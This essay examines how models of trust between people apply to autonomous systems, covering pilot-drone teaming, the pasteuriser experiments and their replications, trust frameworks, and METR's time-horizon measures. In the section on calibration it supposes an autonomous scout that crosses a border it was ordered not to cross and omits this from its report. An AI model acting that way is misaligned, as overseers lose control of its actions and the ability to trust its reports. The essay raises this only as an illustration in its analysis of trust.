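# Trust in human-autonomy teams: how far trust between people is a model for trust in highly autonomous systems

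## What human-autonomy teams are and what trust means in them

A human-autonomy team is made up of one or more people and one or more autonomous machines that have distinct roles and depend on each other's work to reach a common goal. Research on these teams draws on the psychology of human teams and on several decades of work on how people use automated equipment. Trust is one of its main subjects because a person in such a team hands part of the job to a machine whose actions she cannot fully predict. Researchers often explain that trust with theories of trust between people, but they disagree about whether those theories apply to machines.

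Suppose a pilot has to fly over terrain that may hide anti-aircraft missiles. She sends an uncrewed aircraft ahead to scout, telling it which area to search and when she needs an answer. Its onboard software decides which route to take, when to turn back, and which sensor detections to report. If the aircraft reports that a valley is clear, she flies into it. She can't check the report first, because she would have to go there herself to do so.

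Systems close to this are already being flown. In October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A, a jet-powered drone built by Anduril, from his cockpit. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the pilot gave high-level directives, which the drone's software interpreted to carry out manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The US Air Force calls these aircraft semi-autonomous and wants 500 of them ready for combat by 2032. Their planned missions include reconnaissance (Air Force Times, *US Air Force’s CCA program advances with auto-flying software integration*, 2026). The test flights have not yet reached the level of autonomy in the scouting example. Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* lists what the Air Force has yet to establish, including the limits of the drone's tactical autonomy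 and how it would operate if it could no longer receive instructions. The pilot would depend on the drone most if the radio link were lost, because she could no longer correct it.

People also work with autonomous systems in office software, and Google and Asana have both introduced products they call AI teammates. A programmer, for example, gives a coding agent a bug report, and the agent chooses which files to read, rewrites some of them, runs the tests and returns a change. The programmer can read the change line by line before she accepts it, which puts her in a better position than the pilot. But reading everything uses up the time she hoped to save, so she has a reason to skim.

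### What makes it a team

Researchers commonly cite a definition from a 2022 review by the psychologist Thomas O'Neill and colleagues. On their account, the members of a human-autonomy team are interdependent, so each one's work affects what the others can achieve. Each member has a distinct role, and all of them work toward a common goal. The machine also has some agency, meaning it can start or choose actions without a person prompting each one. The pilot and her scout fit this definition because her route depends on its report, its task depends on her mission, and neither does the other's job. The common goal is the condition they fit least clearly. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) ask what it would mean to share a goal with an AI, and find that the definitions in use don't settle the question.

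Agency comes in degrees, so O'Neill and colleagues set a cut-off on a ten-level scale of automation, which runs from manual control at level 1 to a computer that acts and ignores the human at level 10. They chose level 5, where the machine proposes an action and carries it out if a person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto. From level 7 the machine acts without waiting, and near the top of the scale it may not report what it did. The cut-off is generous, since a level 5 scout would ask permission for each change of course, and many people would hesitate to call it autonomous. The scout in the example belongs at level 7 or above.

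The review found 76 empirical studies that met its criteria. O'Neill's *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research* reports that 70 of them measured performance, 39 workload and 24 trust. The most common set-up, used in 18 of the articles, is a scouting task in which a simulated drone's pilot, navigator and photographer have to coordinate to get usable pictures of a series of points. O'Neill acknowledges that all of the research took place in laboratories, with student teams put together for the occasion and little at stake if they failed.

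The full definition also requires that people recognise the machine as a member of the team. O'Neill thinks it likely that people in the studies did, but concedes that the studies did not always establish this. Some of the evidence about trust in machine teammates may therefore come from people who thought they were operating equipment.

### Automation and autonomy

Automation carries out a fixed function, while an autonomous system selects its own actions and adapts to circumstances. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with the example of a pilot. She treats an autopilot as part of the plane's controls and sets a heading much as she would press a button in a lift. But she would recoil if someone replaced her wingman, the pilot who flies alongside to protect her, with an autonomous drone on a dangerous mission. Both machines make sophisticated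 decisions, and a failure in either could kill her. The autopilot's function is rigid, though, and she can easily verify it. With the drone, she gives up control and has to believe that it will help when she needs it.

The scout could be either automated or autonomous. An aircraft that flies a programmed oval over a list of coordinates and transmits every picture is automated, however precise it is. If it can also leave the oval because smoke covers one of the coordinates, and discard nine in ten pictures as uninteresting, the pilot has new questions, such as what the software counts as interesting and what the discarded pictures showed.

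Lyons and colleagues call the difference between automation and autonomy "qualitative and real", but they also write that it lies in the eye of the human beholder, because machines are deterministic and algorithmic. Perhaps the best way to reconcile these claims is to say that the difference depends on what a given person can predict. The engineer who wrote an aircraft's route planner may see a simple rule where the pilot sees a choice, in which case the aircraft is closer to automation for the engineer than for the pilot. If that is right, a machine's autonomy depends partly on who is dealing with it, at least for questions about trust.

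### Tool or teammate

The US military has wanted machines to be "trusted partners" for some time. In *Trusted Partners*, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) described that ambition and judged that intelligent systems at the time were still largely tools. The machines have improved a good deal since, but *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) calls it "still contested" whether an AI system that communicates its abilities and accepts redirection is therefore a teammate.

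Some of those who say "tool" point to what machines lack. In the forum post *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a human-factors researcher who had put the question to colleagues summarised the case for "tool" as a shortage of robust mental models and self-awareness in machines. The usual reply is that a search-and-rescue dog has nothing like a human mind and still seems to belong to the team. That answers anyone who demands human cognition from a teammate, but it is a weaker answer to the objection in *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (2023) that machines have nothing to lose, because a dog can get hurt. If a machine scout misses a missile battery, the pilot may die, but the scout has no point of view from which anything bad could happen to it.

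Other objections concern the effects of the word. In *Can AI Make the Team*, an article in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni said that calling AI a partner anthropomorphises it. He argued that people have to consider a human partner's feelings, whereas with a machine only the answers matter. Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With “Human-AI Collaboration”*, argues that talk of collaboration is unfair because it credits the machine with work that people did, many of them poorly treated workers in the Global South. This objection would still apply if the machines were better.

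The most interesting argument for seeing machines as teammates comes from Lyons and colleagues. They hold that close cooperation with a partner one cannot fully predict triggers social habits that humans evolved for hunting and fighting in groups, and that a machine can benefit from those habits under the right conditions. There is some evidence on this, but it is mixed. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* describes an experiment by Walliser and colleagues in which participants worked with a human or an autonomous partner, either collaborating with it or directing it like a tool. People in the collaborative condition sent more messages about the task, and they sent as many to the machine as to the human. However, participants sent acknowledgements and messages about performance only to humans. A later review, *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, reports that people tend to see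 AI as a subordinate and find working with it less meaningful than working with another person.

*Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* uses "teammate" in a more modest sense. It says that viewing AI as a prospective teammate "does not imply human-like agency", and it treats the label as a prompt to work out who has authority over what. This use is hard to object to, but it removes most of the justification for borrowing a theory of trust from human teams, since those theories are about agents with motives.

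Human-AI teams vary widely, which is a reason to be wary of general conclusions about them. Hughes and Habli sorted 53 experimental papers on such teams by how the teams were organised and found five quite different types. In one study, a person and an AI checked faces at the door of a restricted building. In another, two people and an AI flew a reconnaissance mission. Both studies used the same term for what they studied, but a finding about trust in one setting may tell us little about trust in the other. Calling a group a team also does not guarantee that it performs well. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* cites research in which combinations of humans and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

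This dispute is partly about vocabulary. The rest is about whether the pilot needs to think about what her scout is trying to do, or could learn everything she needs to know from a good table of its error rates.

### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and calibration

Trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions because one expects the other to act well. The one who trusts is the trustor, and the one who is trusted is the trustee. Mayer and colleagues proposed this definition in 1995 for people in organisations, and Lyons and colleagues apply it to machines. Konaev and colleagues instead define trust as a person's confidence that a system can do its tasks and that its conclusions are reliable. The pilot might trust her scout in this second sense but not the first, if she feels confident in it but is unwilling to stake her life on it. Some philosophers deny that "trust" is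 the right word for any attitude toward a machine.

Trustworthiness consists of the trustee's properties that make trust warranted, whatever the trustor feels. A faulty software update could make the scout less trustworthy without changing the pilot's trust.

Reliance is behaviour that depends on the trustee. It often accompanies trust, but the pilot can have either without the other.

- **Reliance without trust.** Her squadron has one scout, and she believes that it misses things. Her orders are to go anyway. She sends it, reads its report and flies through the valley it marked as clear, tense the whole way. She depends on the scout completely, and she does so because of the order and not because she expects it to do well.
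- **Trust without reliance.** A week later she has a better scout and would stake her life on its word. But a satellite picture has already answered her question, so the aircraft stays on the ground.

Someone who had only the flight logs would misjudge trust on both days. Experiments also show a gap between trust and behavior. Lyons and colleagues cite work by Chien and colleagues on software that prompted people to re-route a drone. When participants could see why the software recommended the new route, they complied twice as often, and an earlier correlation between trust and compliance disappeared, so trust did not drive the increase. This may be because people who can see the reasons judge each request on its merits, and their general opinion of the machine stops mattering much.

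Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how trustworthy it is. A pilot who trusts a good scout too little leaves it in the hangar, while one who trusts a scout too much flies into a valley that nobody has properly searched. The right level of trust also depends on the circumstances. If the scout spots vehicles well in open desert and badly under trees, a pilot who trusts it equally in both places trusts it too much or too little in at least one. So raising trust is not an improvement in itself. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* cites a finding that transparency can make people accept an AI's advice more often whether or not the advice is correct.

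Researchers usually call trust calibrated when it matches a system's capabilities. Trustworthiness may also include integrity, roughly whether the trustee keeps to acceptable principles when it could do otherwise. An autonomous scout with excellent sensors might stray over a border it had orders not to cross and leave this out of its report. A pilot whose trust matched the quality of its sensors would be well calibrated by the usual standard but wrong about the scout's integrity, which she also cares about.

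### Three questions in one

Bales, Hayman and colleagues (2025), in *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference in human-autonomy teaming*, write that as autonomous systems grow more sophisticated, interaction with them "can be accurately described in terms of human-human teaming". *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* argues instead that trust, autonomy and related concepts "do not directly port" from teams of people to teams with machines.

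Bales and colleagues state the comparison as a premise, but their experiment does not test it. Ten students watched a simulated robot arm place blocks with either 90% or 30% accuracy and moved a slider to report their trust while electrodes recorded their brain activity. None of them worked with a human partner. Bales and colleagues also concede that the two-way exchange by which human teammates build trust is "effectively severed" when one teammate is a machine. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* is a conceptual argument, and its claim that machines cannot be vulnerable does not show how people respond to them. To some extent, the two papers address different questions.

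The descriptive question is whether people trust machines as they trust other people, which could mean several things. People might weigh the same considerations in both cases (the standard list for human trustees is ability, benevolence and integrity), their trust might grow and collapse in the same pattern, or it might be equally strong. Experiments can settle much of this, and trust could turn out to be similar in some of these ways but not others.

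Whether people should trust machines in this way is a normative question that no survey can answer. Even if every pilot in the Air Force believed that her scout cared about her, the belief could still be false. People might also refuse a machine a kind of trust that it had earned.

The design question is whether engineers should build machines that invite such trust. A version of this question is the title of a 2025 collection of essays, *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* Answering the normative question does not settle the design question, because designers also have to consider what people will do under pressure. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* warns that features such as a voice or eye contact superficially imitate human abilities and lead people to expect more than the machine can do. Lyons and colleagues see an opportunity in the same tendency, because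 social habits make joint action more fluent. A scout that talked like a wingman might well be quicker to work with in a fight, but it might also mislead the pilot about what it will do once radio contact is lost.

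## How models of trust between people were applied to machines

In the 1970s the engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested that trust might shape how people use automated equipment, much as it shapes how they deal with each other. In papers published in 1987 and 1994, Bonnie Muir, who studied the operators of automated industrial plants, proposed an account of what such trust consists of. She combined two theories of trust between people, one about couples and one about society at large, into a model of trust in machines. Many later models build on hers.

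### Couples, surgeons and machines

The psychologists John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna published their theory of trust in close relationships in 1985. On their account, trust starts with predictability, when a woman can anticipate what her partner will do because he behaves consistently. Dependability comes next, once she has seen him in situations where he could have let her down and has moved from judging his individual acts to judging what kind of person he is. The last component is faith, which goes beyond anything she has evidence for. If her husband always phones when he is late, she can predict that he will. If she believes that he would look after her through a long illness, though nothing like that has ever happened to them, she has faith in him.

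The sociologist Bernard Barber studied what people expect of each other more than how trust grows. In 1983 he distinguished three expectations. People expect the natural and moral order to persist. They expect someone who holds a role to perform it competently, as a patient expects of a surgeon. And they expect people in positions of responsibility to put others' interests before their own when duty requires it, which Barber called fiduciary responsibility. A surgeon who recommends a needless operation for the fee may be competent, but she fails to meet this third expectation.

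*A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) reproduces a table in which Muir crossed the two theories. Barber's expectations form the rows, with persistence split into three, and Rempel's components form the columns. Each of the fifteen cells gives an example of what someone might expect, often of a trustee called "j". The competence row contains the expectation that j's behaviour is predictable, the belief that j has a dependable nature, and the expectation that j will stay dependable in future. The two theories therefore remain separate dimensions. For example, an operator could find a machine's competence predictable so far and still have no faith that it will last.

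The letter j can stand for a person or a machine. This causes few problems in the competence row but more in the responsibility row, because a surgeon has interests of her own that she can put second to a patient's, and a pump has none. The meaning of faith also changed when the model was applied to machines. Muir defined faith in a machine as the expectation that it will perform in future situations about which its past behaviour provides no evidence. The wife in the example expects her husband to cope with her illness, but she also expects him to care about her, which Muir's definition leaves out.

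### The pasteuriser experiments

In 1996, Muir and Moray published two experiments that tested the model with a simulated milk-pasteurising plant. The participants were mostly graduate students with some engineering background. In the simulation, a pump sent raw milk from a vat through a heater. Milk at the right temperature counted as output. If it was too hot, it burned and was wasted, and if it was too cold, it went round again. Participants set the heater by hand, but they could either type in the pump's flow rate or leave it to an automatic controller.

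Some of the pumps had faults. In Jieun Lee's later reconstruction of the task, a faulty pump either delivered 10% more than the operator asked for or varied at random around the requested amount. The flow rate display could be wrong in the same two ways, even if the pump worked perfectly. After each run, the operators rated the pump on several scales, including competence, predictability and overall trust.

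As Muir had predicted, operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence reduced that trust, even one that didn't affect the plant's output. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and took manual control when they distrusted it. The more they trusted it, the less they monitored it. Muir and Moray concluded that models of trust between people capture "some important aspects" of trust in machines. Competence had the clearest support, and it was also the easiest part of Barber's theory to transfer.

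They also found that operators who came to distrust one function of a component trusted its other functions less, but did not extend the distrust to independent components in the same plant. Similarly, someone who catches one colleague in a mistake does not usually trust other colleagues less. But a sensible engineer with no social instincts would respond the same way, because faults within a component are more likely to share a cause than faults in independent components.

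Muir had expected the components of trust to become important in the same order as in couples, starting with predictability and ending with faith. In the experiment the order was reversed, with faith the best predictor of overall trust at first, then dependability, and finally predictability. In *Trust in automation*, an influential review from 2004, Lee and See explain this by noting that operators had read a description of what the automation was for before they used it, so they could form a view of its purpose but not of its track record. Lee and See point out that members of a temporary team similarly have to trust each other at once, without a history to go on, and don't go through the stages seen in couples. If Lee and See are right, the reversed order is not evidence that trust in machines is different in kind from trust in people.

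The wording of the questionnaire also makes the result less strange. In Jieun Lee's adapted version, the question about faith is how far the pump will be able to cope with other system states in future. A new operator who gives a high answer is guessing optimistically about the pump's capability. She need not have any view about its motives, and the question doesn't support the resemblance to marriage that the word "faith" suggests.

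Responsibility also means something different when it is applied to a machine. For Barber, a surgeon is responsible when she puts her patient first. In the questionnaire, a pump is responsible to the extent that it does the task it was built for and maintains the volume in the system. So when Muir and Moray found that competence mattered more than responsibility, they were comparing two judgements about whether the pump worked.

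### Repeating the experiment

The order that begins with faith became a standard finding in the literature, and nobody directly repeated the experiment for over two decades. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, then reprogrammed the plant and followed the original procedure. Jieun Lee's thesis gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment. Twelve male students at the University of Tsukuba in Japan took part, more than in the original. They trained for at least eight sessions and then ran all nine combinations of accurate and faulty pumps and displays. Three crashed the plant by failing to keep enough milk in the vat, so the analysis covers the other nine.

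Dependability was the best predictor of overall trust at all four points the researchers checked, from the operators' first use of the automatic pump to their last run on a plant without faults. It accounted for between 86% and 92% of the variation in overall trust at each point, while faith never accounted for more than 69%. Responsibility was also a better predictor than competence in eight of the nine combinations.

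Long, Lee and colleagues (2022) report two further attempts in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, one of them with engineering students to match the original participants more closely. In both, dependability was the best predictor at the start, and predictability and faith contributed later. Jieun Lee's thesis describes an experiment that overlaps with this work. Twelve engineering undergraduates took part, half of them women, and the analysis covers ten of them. Dependability was the best predictor at three of the four points, but at the end of training faith was the best and dependability the worst. Lee suggests that faith may take over once people feel they understand how the machine works.

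Familiarity with automation could explain the difference from 1996, as the Japanese replication suggests, since people had lived with far more of it by 2018 than in the late 1980s, when Muir collected her data. Operators in the first replication left the pump on automatic about 64% of the time, against about 12% in the original. But the engineering students used the automatic pump only about 27% of the time, and dependability still predicted their trust at most points, so heavy use of automation can't be the whole explanation. The simulation also differed. Lee's team had to guess some of the original settings and chose a much lower default flow rate, which may have made faults harder to notice. Three of the twelve operators in the first replication noticed no faults.

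The case for dependability also has weaknesses. The researchers looked for the best predictor with stepwise regression, which adds one rating at a time, each time choosing the one that explains most of the remaining variation. With nine people, one or two answers can change which rating comes out best. The ratings also overlapped heavily, and at two of the four points in the first replication, predictability and dependability were so closely correlated that the analysis could not properly separate them. When the researchers left dependability out at one of these points, predictability and faith together explained 84% of the variation.

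A simpler problem is that the operator rated dependability by how far she could count on the pump to do its job, and overall trust by how far she trusted the pump. Most people would struggle to say how these differ. If dependability predicts trust because the two words mean nearly the same thing, we learn little from the result about what trust in the pump consists of.

It would therefore be a mistake to replace "faith comes first" with "dependability comes first" as the law of how trust in machines develops. The replications show that the original order is not robust, though they all use small samples and come from an overlapping group of researchers. They also raise some doubt about Lee and See's explanation. The new operators read a detailed manual before they started, so they too had read about the plant's purpose before they saw how it performed, yet faith did not come first. One could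 reply that the manual also explained how the plant worked, which would support dependability. But then the explanation fits either order, and it can predict which comes first only if we know beforehand which kind of information people will take from what they read.

The results are easier to interpret when experimenters changed the machine and measured the effect on trust. Lee and See cite Muir and Moray and a later study for the finding that a small fault with unpredictable effects damages trust more than a large but constant one. An operator can compensate for a pump that always delivers 10% too much. In the first replication, a display with random errors lowered average trust from 83 to 75 out of 100, while faults in the pump itself had no clear effect on overall trust. Predictability can evidently affect trust even when ratings of it come last in a regression.

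### Ability, integrity and benevolence

While Muir was developing her model, organisational researchers were working on trust between colleagues, managers and firms. Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman reviewed this work in 1995 and reduced the reasons for trusting someone to three. Ability is the trustee's skill in a particular domain. Integrity is the trustee's adherence to principles that the trustor finds acceptable. Benevolence is the trustee's wish to do good to the trustor for the trustor's own sake. An accountant who is skilled and honest but doesn't care whether a client prospers has ability and integrity but lacks benevolence towards that client.

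These three are properties that the trustor believes the trustee has, rather than stages like Rempel's, so they are easier to apply to a stranger or a machine. Lee and See adapted them for automation in 2004, using three terms that John Lee and Neville Moray had introduced in 1992. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliably. Process is how it works, particularly whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether its use matches their intent.

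Lee and See sorted the components of fourteen earlier accounts of trust under these headings. The table below shows how they sorted those of the three theories discussed here.

| Lee and See's term | Terms for trust between people | What the pairing keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Ability (Mayer), predictability (Rempel), competence (Barber) | Judging the trustee by results in a particular task | The difference between doing a job well and doing it consistently |
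| Process | Integrity (Mayer), dependability (Rempel), persistence (Barber) | Looking past single results to what produces them | Principles that the trustee could have broken |
| Purpose | Benevolence (Mayer), faith (Rempel), fiduciary responsibility (Barber) | Whether the trustee's ends fit the trustor's | Concern for the trustor, and ends that are the trustee's own |

The row for performance is the most convincing. A pilot can judge a human scout by what he has found and missed, and she can judge a machine the same way. The drawback is that performance covers both capability and reliability, which a pilot may need to assess separately. A scout that finds 80% of vehicles in all weather calls for different tactics from one that finds nearly all of them on clear days and half of them in fog, even if both have the same average.

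Pairing process with integrity is harder to defend. Both concern what lies behind individual results. But when we praise a person's integrity, we usually have in mind that she could have done otherwise, as when an official refuses a bribe she could have taken. An automatic controller always follows its algorithm, whether the algorithm is good or bad. It is sensible to ask whether the algorithm suits the situation, but that is closer to a question about competence.

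Lee and See acknowledge that purpose is a difficult basis for trust in automation. Automation has no intentions, they write, so it cannot have the loyalty, benevolence or shared values that are most central to trust between people. Their solution is that automation embodies its designers' intentions. This gives the operator intentions to consider, but it changes whom she is trusting. Knowing the purpose of a machine supports trust only if the designers' aims fit those of the person who relies on it. If an insurer builds software to keep payouts low, for example, a claimant who learns this has good reason to trust the software to serve the insurer, and less reason to trust it with her claim.

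Muir had kept Barber's expectations and Rempel's components as separate dimensions, so her table allowed for faith in a machine's competence. Lee and See treat them as near-equivalents, grouping competence with predictability and faith with benevolence. In their scheme, an operator who believes that the pump will work in conditions it has never operated in counts as trusting its purpose, although her belief is about its performance. This is why the early optimism in the pasteuriser experiment came to be described as trust at the level of purpose.

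The boundaries are loose elsewhere too. Lee and See place predictability under performance when it comes from Rempel's account, but under process when it comes from Jennings's 1967 account. Still, there is some evidence that people can tell the three terms apart. In Lee and Moray's experiment, which also used a simulated pasteuriser, changes in how well the system performed had the most effect on ratings of performance, while the presence of a fault had the most effect on ratings of process. The three terms seem to describe different things that operators notice about a machine. The experiment had no human trustee for comparison, so it does not show whether operators notice the same things about people.

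### Dependability and transparency

More recent pairings of trust between people with trust in machines can be much looser. *Building trust in the age of human-machine interaction* (Chauhan, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), an opinion paper that draws on the research literature, matches four elements of each. It equates dependability in a person with transparency in a machine, on the grounds that both "express reliability of intentions and actions".

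Treating transparency as a kind of dependability doesn't work, because a machine can have either property without the other. One scout might display every step of its reasoning, which lets the pilot see that it misses one vehicle in three under trees. It is highly transparent, but she shouldn't depend on it in a forest. Another might give no explanations but have flown a thousand missions over forest and missed nothing. As far as anyone can tell, it is dependable, though it is completely opaque. Transparency is still worth having because it helps people find out whether a machine is dependable.

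Chauhan and colleagues don't stick to the equation. They say in their discussion of predictability in robots that dependable and consistent actions lead to trust, and they list transparency and dependability as separate requirements for military uses.

Someone could arrive at Chauhan and colleagues' pairing of dependability with transparency by plausible steps. Lee and See put Rempel's dependability under process, and they say that operators tend to trust a machine's process if they can understand its algorithms and the algorithms seem capable of doing the job. Without the second condition, dependability becomes a matter of being understandable, which is roughly transparency. Chauhan and colleagues may not have reasoned this way, but the example shows how terms can lose their meaning when researchers pair them with terms that are already paired with others.

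The paper's other pairings have similar problems. It matches generosity with predictability, but a miser can be predictable. It matches competence with "autonomy and flexibility", but a machine can act very independently and still perform badly. It describes sincerity in people as honesty and fairness, but matches it with a robot's emotional engagement, meaning how warm and empathetic the robot appears. We would normally call a person insincere for showing warmth they didn't feel. The paper presents all these parallels as conceptual bridges and does not claim to have tested them.

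A fair way to test such a pairing is to replace the human term with the machine term in an argument about whether to trust, and see whether the argument still holds. Ability and performance mostly pass. "She has never let me down, so I will rely on her" is reasonable, and remains so for a machine with a long record. "I can see how it reached its answer, so I will rely on it" is reasonable only if the process I can see is sound.

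### Whether more autonomy makes trust more interpersonal

Information systems researchers can avoid forced pairings by keeping two vocabularies. Human-like trust in a technology rests on its perceived ability, integrity and benevolence, while system-like trust rests on its functionality, reliability and helpfulness. The terms correspond, but the system-like ones imply less about the technology. For example, a help menu can be helpful by giving people the assistance they need, without having any goodwill towards them. By this distinction, the pasteuriser questionnaire measured system-like trust but used human-like names for some of it.

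One common hypothesis is that the interpersonal model of trust fits machines better as they become more autonomous. Bales and colleagues assumed a strong form of this hypothesis. The argument is that a pump with a set target has almost nothing to decide, so its operator only has to ask whether it works, while an autonomous scout has far more to decide. If the scout leaves a vehicle out of its report, its sensors may have failed, but it may also have detected the vehicle and ranked it as unimportant. The pilot then wants to know what the scout was trying to do, which sounds like a question about intent.

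The hypothesis also explains why a good table of error rates would not tell the pilot everything she needs. Such a table covers only tested conditions, but a machine with discretion partly chooses the conditions it ends up in, and it may choose untested ones. To predict how it will behave there, the pilot needs some idea of its goals, and we use much the same reasoning to predict people in unfamiliar situations.

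In Lee and See's version of the hypothesis, which is about perception, people may attribute intentions and motives to automation as it becomes more sophisticated and takes on human characteristics such as speech. They treat sophistication and human characteristics together, but the two can vary separately. An autopilot with a friendly voice has human characteristics but very little discretion, while a silent scout that plans its own route has a lot of discretion and no human characteristics. A pilot should wonder about the scout's motives if discretion makes trust interpersonal, and about the autopilot's if human characteristics do. We can't tell which explanation is right by comparing a simple, silent machine with a sophisticated, talking one, because the machines differ in both respects. The difference matters to designers, who can usually change a machine's voice more easily than its autonomy.

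Discretion alone may not be enough to make people ask about a machine's intent. The controller of a bank of lifts decides which passengers to collect first, yet hardly anyone asks whether it is benevolent, perhaps because the stakes are low and the lift always comes in the end. If that is the reason, people start to ask about intent when a machine has discretion and could also use it against their interests, especially where they would not find out in time. The scout meets all of these conditions. Trust in an autonomous system might therefore become more interpersonal in some uses than in others, even if the system's level of autonomy stays the same.

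The experiments behind the interpersonal model for machines cannot settle this, because they used a pump with little or no discretion. A direct test would vary how much a machine decides for itself while keeping its voice, appearance and success rate the same. If the hypothesis is right, beliefs about the machine's integrity and benevolence should explain more of people's trust as its discretion grows. Comparisons of human and machine partners address a related question, but they usually change the partner's identity without varying its discretion.

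Even if such a test supported the hypothesis, it would show how people think about autonomous machines, not whether they are right to think that way. Whether they are right depends on which component of Mayer's model is considered. As a machine gains discretion, it could break more rules and leave more out of a report, so questions that resemble questions about integrity become more pressing and have real answers. It is much less clear that discretion brings a machine closer to benevolence. A scout with complete freedom to choose its route need have no more concern for the pilot than one that flies a fixed oval. Appealing to the designers' intentions also helps less, because software that learned its behaviour from data may do things that its designers did not intend. Kate Devitt's two-component model, which keeps competence and integrity and drops benevolence, fits this pattern better than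 a model that keeps all three.

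## What capability means for an autonomous system

In *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosopher Kate Devitt based her two-component model of trust on management research. She considered this a better starting point than philosophy, which has traditionally reserved trust for conscious agents. She writes the model as T = f(C, I), where T is trust, C is competence and I is integrity. Competence consists of skills, reliability and experience, and integrity consists of motives, honesty and character. Devitt does not specify the function f, so we don't know how much of one component could make up for a lack of the other.

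The competence half is easy to apply to the pilot's scout, at least at first. Its skills might include recognising vehicles from the air and planning a route around smoke. It is reliable if it does these things as well on its fortieth flight as on its first, and as well in haze as in sunshine. Its experience is presumably the number of missions it has flown and the kinds of terrain it has covered.

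### Whether reliability is part of competence

An anonymous reviewer of Devitt's chapter objected that the model confuses what produces competence with what indicates it. Skills and experience make a carpenter competent, but according to the reviewer, his reliability is only how customers can tell that he is.

Devitt replied with the example of a skilled carpenter with years of experience who starts drinking after his divorce and stops doing dependable work. She would call him incompetent during this period, though his skills and experience haven't changed. She concludes that reliability is a separate property of a trustworthy system, and that it requires things skill and experience don't guarantee, such as the ability to adapt and backups for when something fails.

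The carpenter example shows that reliability can change while skill and experience stay fixed. It doesn't show that reliability is part of competence, because many people would call him a competent carpenter who has become unreliable. Part of the disagreement may come from the word "reliability". The reviewer's point is right if the word means a record of past successes, which is evidence about the carpenter. Devitt's is right if it means his present tendency to succeed, which is a fact about him whether or not anyone has kept a record.

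The objection seems stronger against experience. A human pilot usually improves over a thousand hours of flying. But if engineers copy a scout aircraft's software onto a new aircraft, the new one has all the old one's skills before its first flight. If they instead replace the scout's software, its logbook describes the flights of a different program. A machine's experience is therefore mostly evidence about its skills and reliability, and only while the machine stays the same.

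Capability is what a machine can do in a given domain, and reliability is how consistently it does it. Distinguishing them matters more than whether we call both "competence", because a machine can have a lot of one and little of the other.

### Sixteen hours or four

The best-known figures on this difference come from AI models that write software. The research organisation METR, which tests how much AI systems can do without help, introduced a measure called the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR first estimates how long each task in a large set takes a human expert, usually by paying experts to do it. It then has an AI agent attempt each task several times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is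 defined the same way.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how hard the task is, not how long the agent works unsupervised. The agent usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

In May 2026 METR reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. Its 80% horizon is much shorter. The technology writer Ramez Naam gives it as four hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, and others have put it nearer three. Someone who hears "sixteen hours" and someone who hears "four hours" could form very different opinions of the same model, and the figures would support either opinion.

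METR looked at how GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, did on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its success rate near 50% therefore depended mostly on which tasks it could do, and only partly on how consistently it did them. So it is too simple to treat the 50% figure as a model's capability and the gap between the two figures as its unreliability.

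A pilot would want to know whether a scout's failures follow a pattern. Suppose one scout always finds the vehicles in open valleys and never in wooded ones, and half the valleys are wooded. Another scout misses half the time everywhere, at random. Both succeed 50% of the time. The pilot can learn not to send the first scout to wooded valleys. She can't predict the second scout's misses, but she can send it twice, and if the misses are independent, both passes will fail only a quarter of the time. Sending the first scout over a wooded valley again would be useless. Devitt counts redundancy among the things that make machines trustworthy, and mentions that a Boeing 747 can fly on one of its four engines. That kind of redundancy works much less well for copies of a single program, because they tend to make the same mistake when given the same input.

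METR's numbers are also uncertain. When METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks, its estimate for the same GPT-5 model rose from 138 to 214 minutes. The new set had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of these. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, ran from 5 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because the best models solve nearly every task in the set, which leaves few tasks to show where their limits are. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the figure for Mythos Preview is best read as evidence that its horizon is long, but not of how long.

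In November 2026 METR released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who produced the update, warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measuring these capabilities is also becoming harder.

### How reliable is reliable enough

Whether 80% is good enough depends on what happens the other 20% of the time. Devitt suggests that on a scale from 0 to 1, a patient might need to trust a surgeon at 0.99 before agreeing to brain surgery, while a shopper needs to trust a checkout clerk at only 0.65. She offers these numbers as illustrations and doesn't derive them. The following calculation, which isn't hers, treats degrees of trust as probabilities of success to show what could justify numbers like these.

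Suppose that a person gains B if she delegates a task and the machine succeeds, and loses L if it fails. If she doesn't delegate, she gains and loses nothing. When the machine's chance of success is p, she can expect to gain pB − (1 − p)L from delegating. This is positive when

p > L / (L + B).

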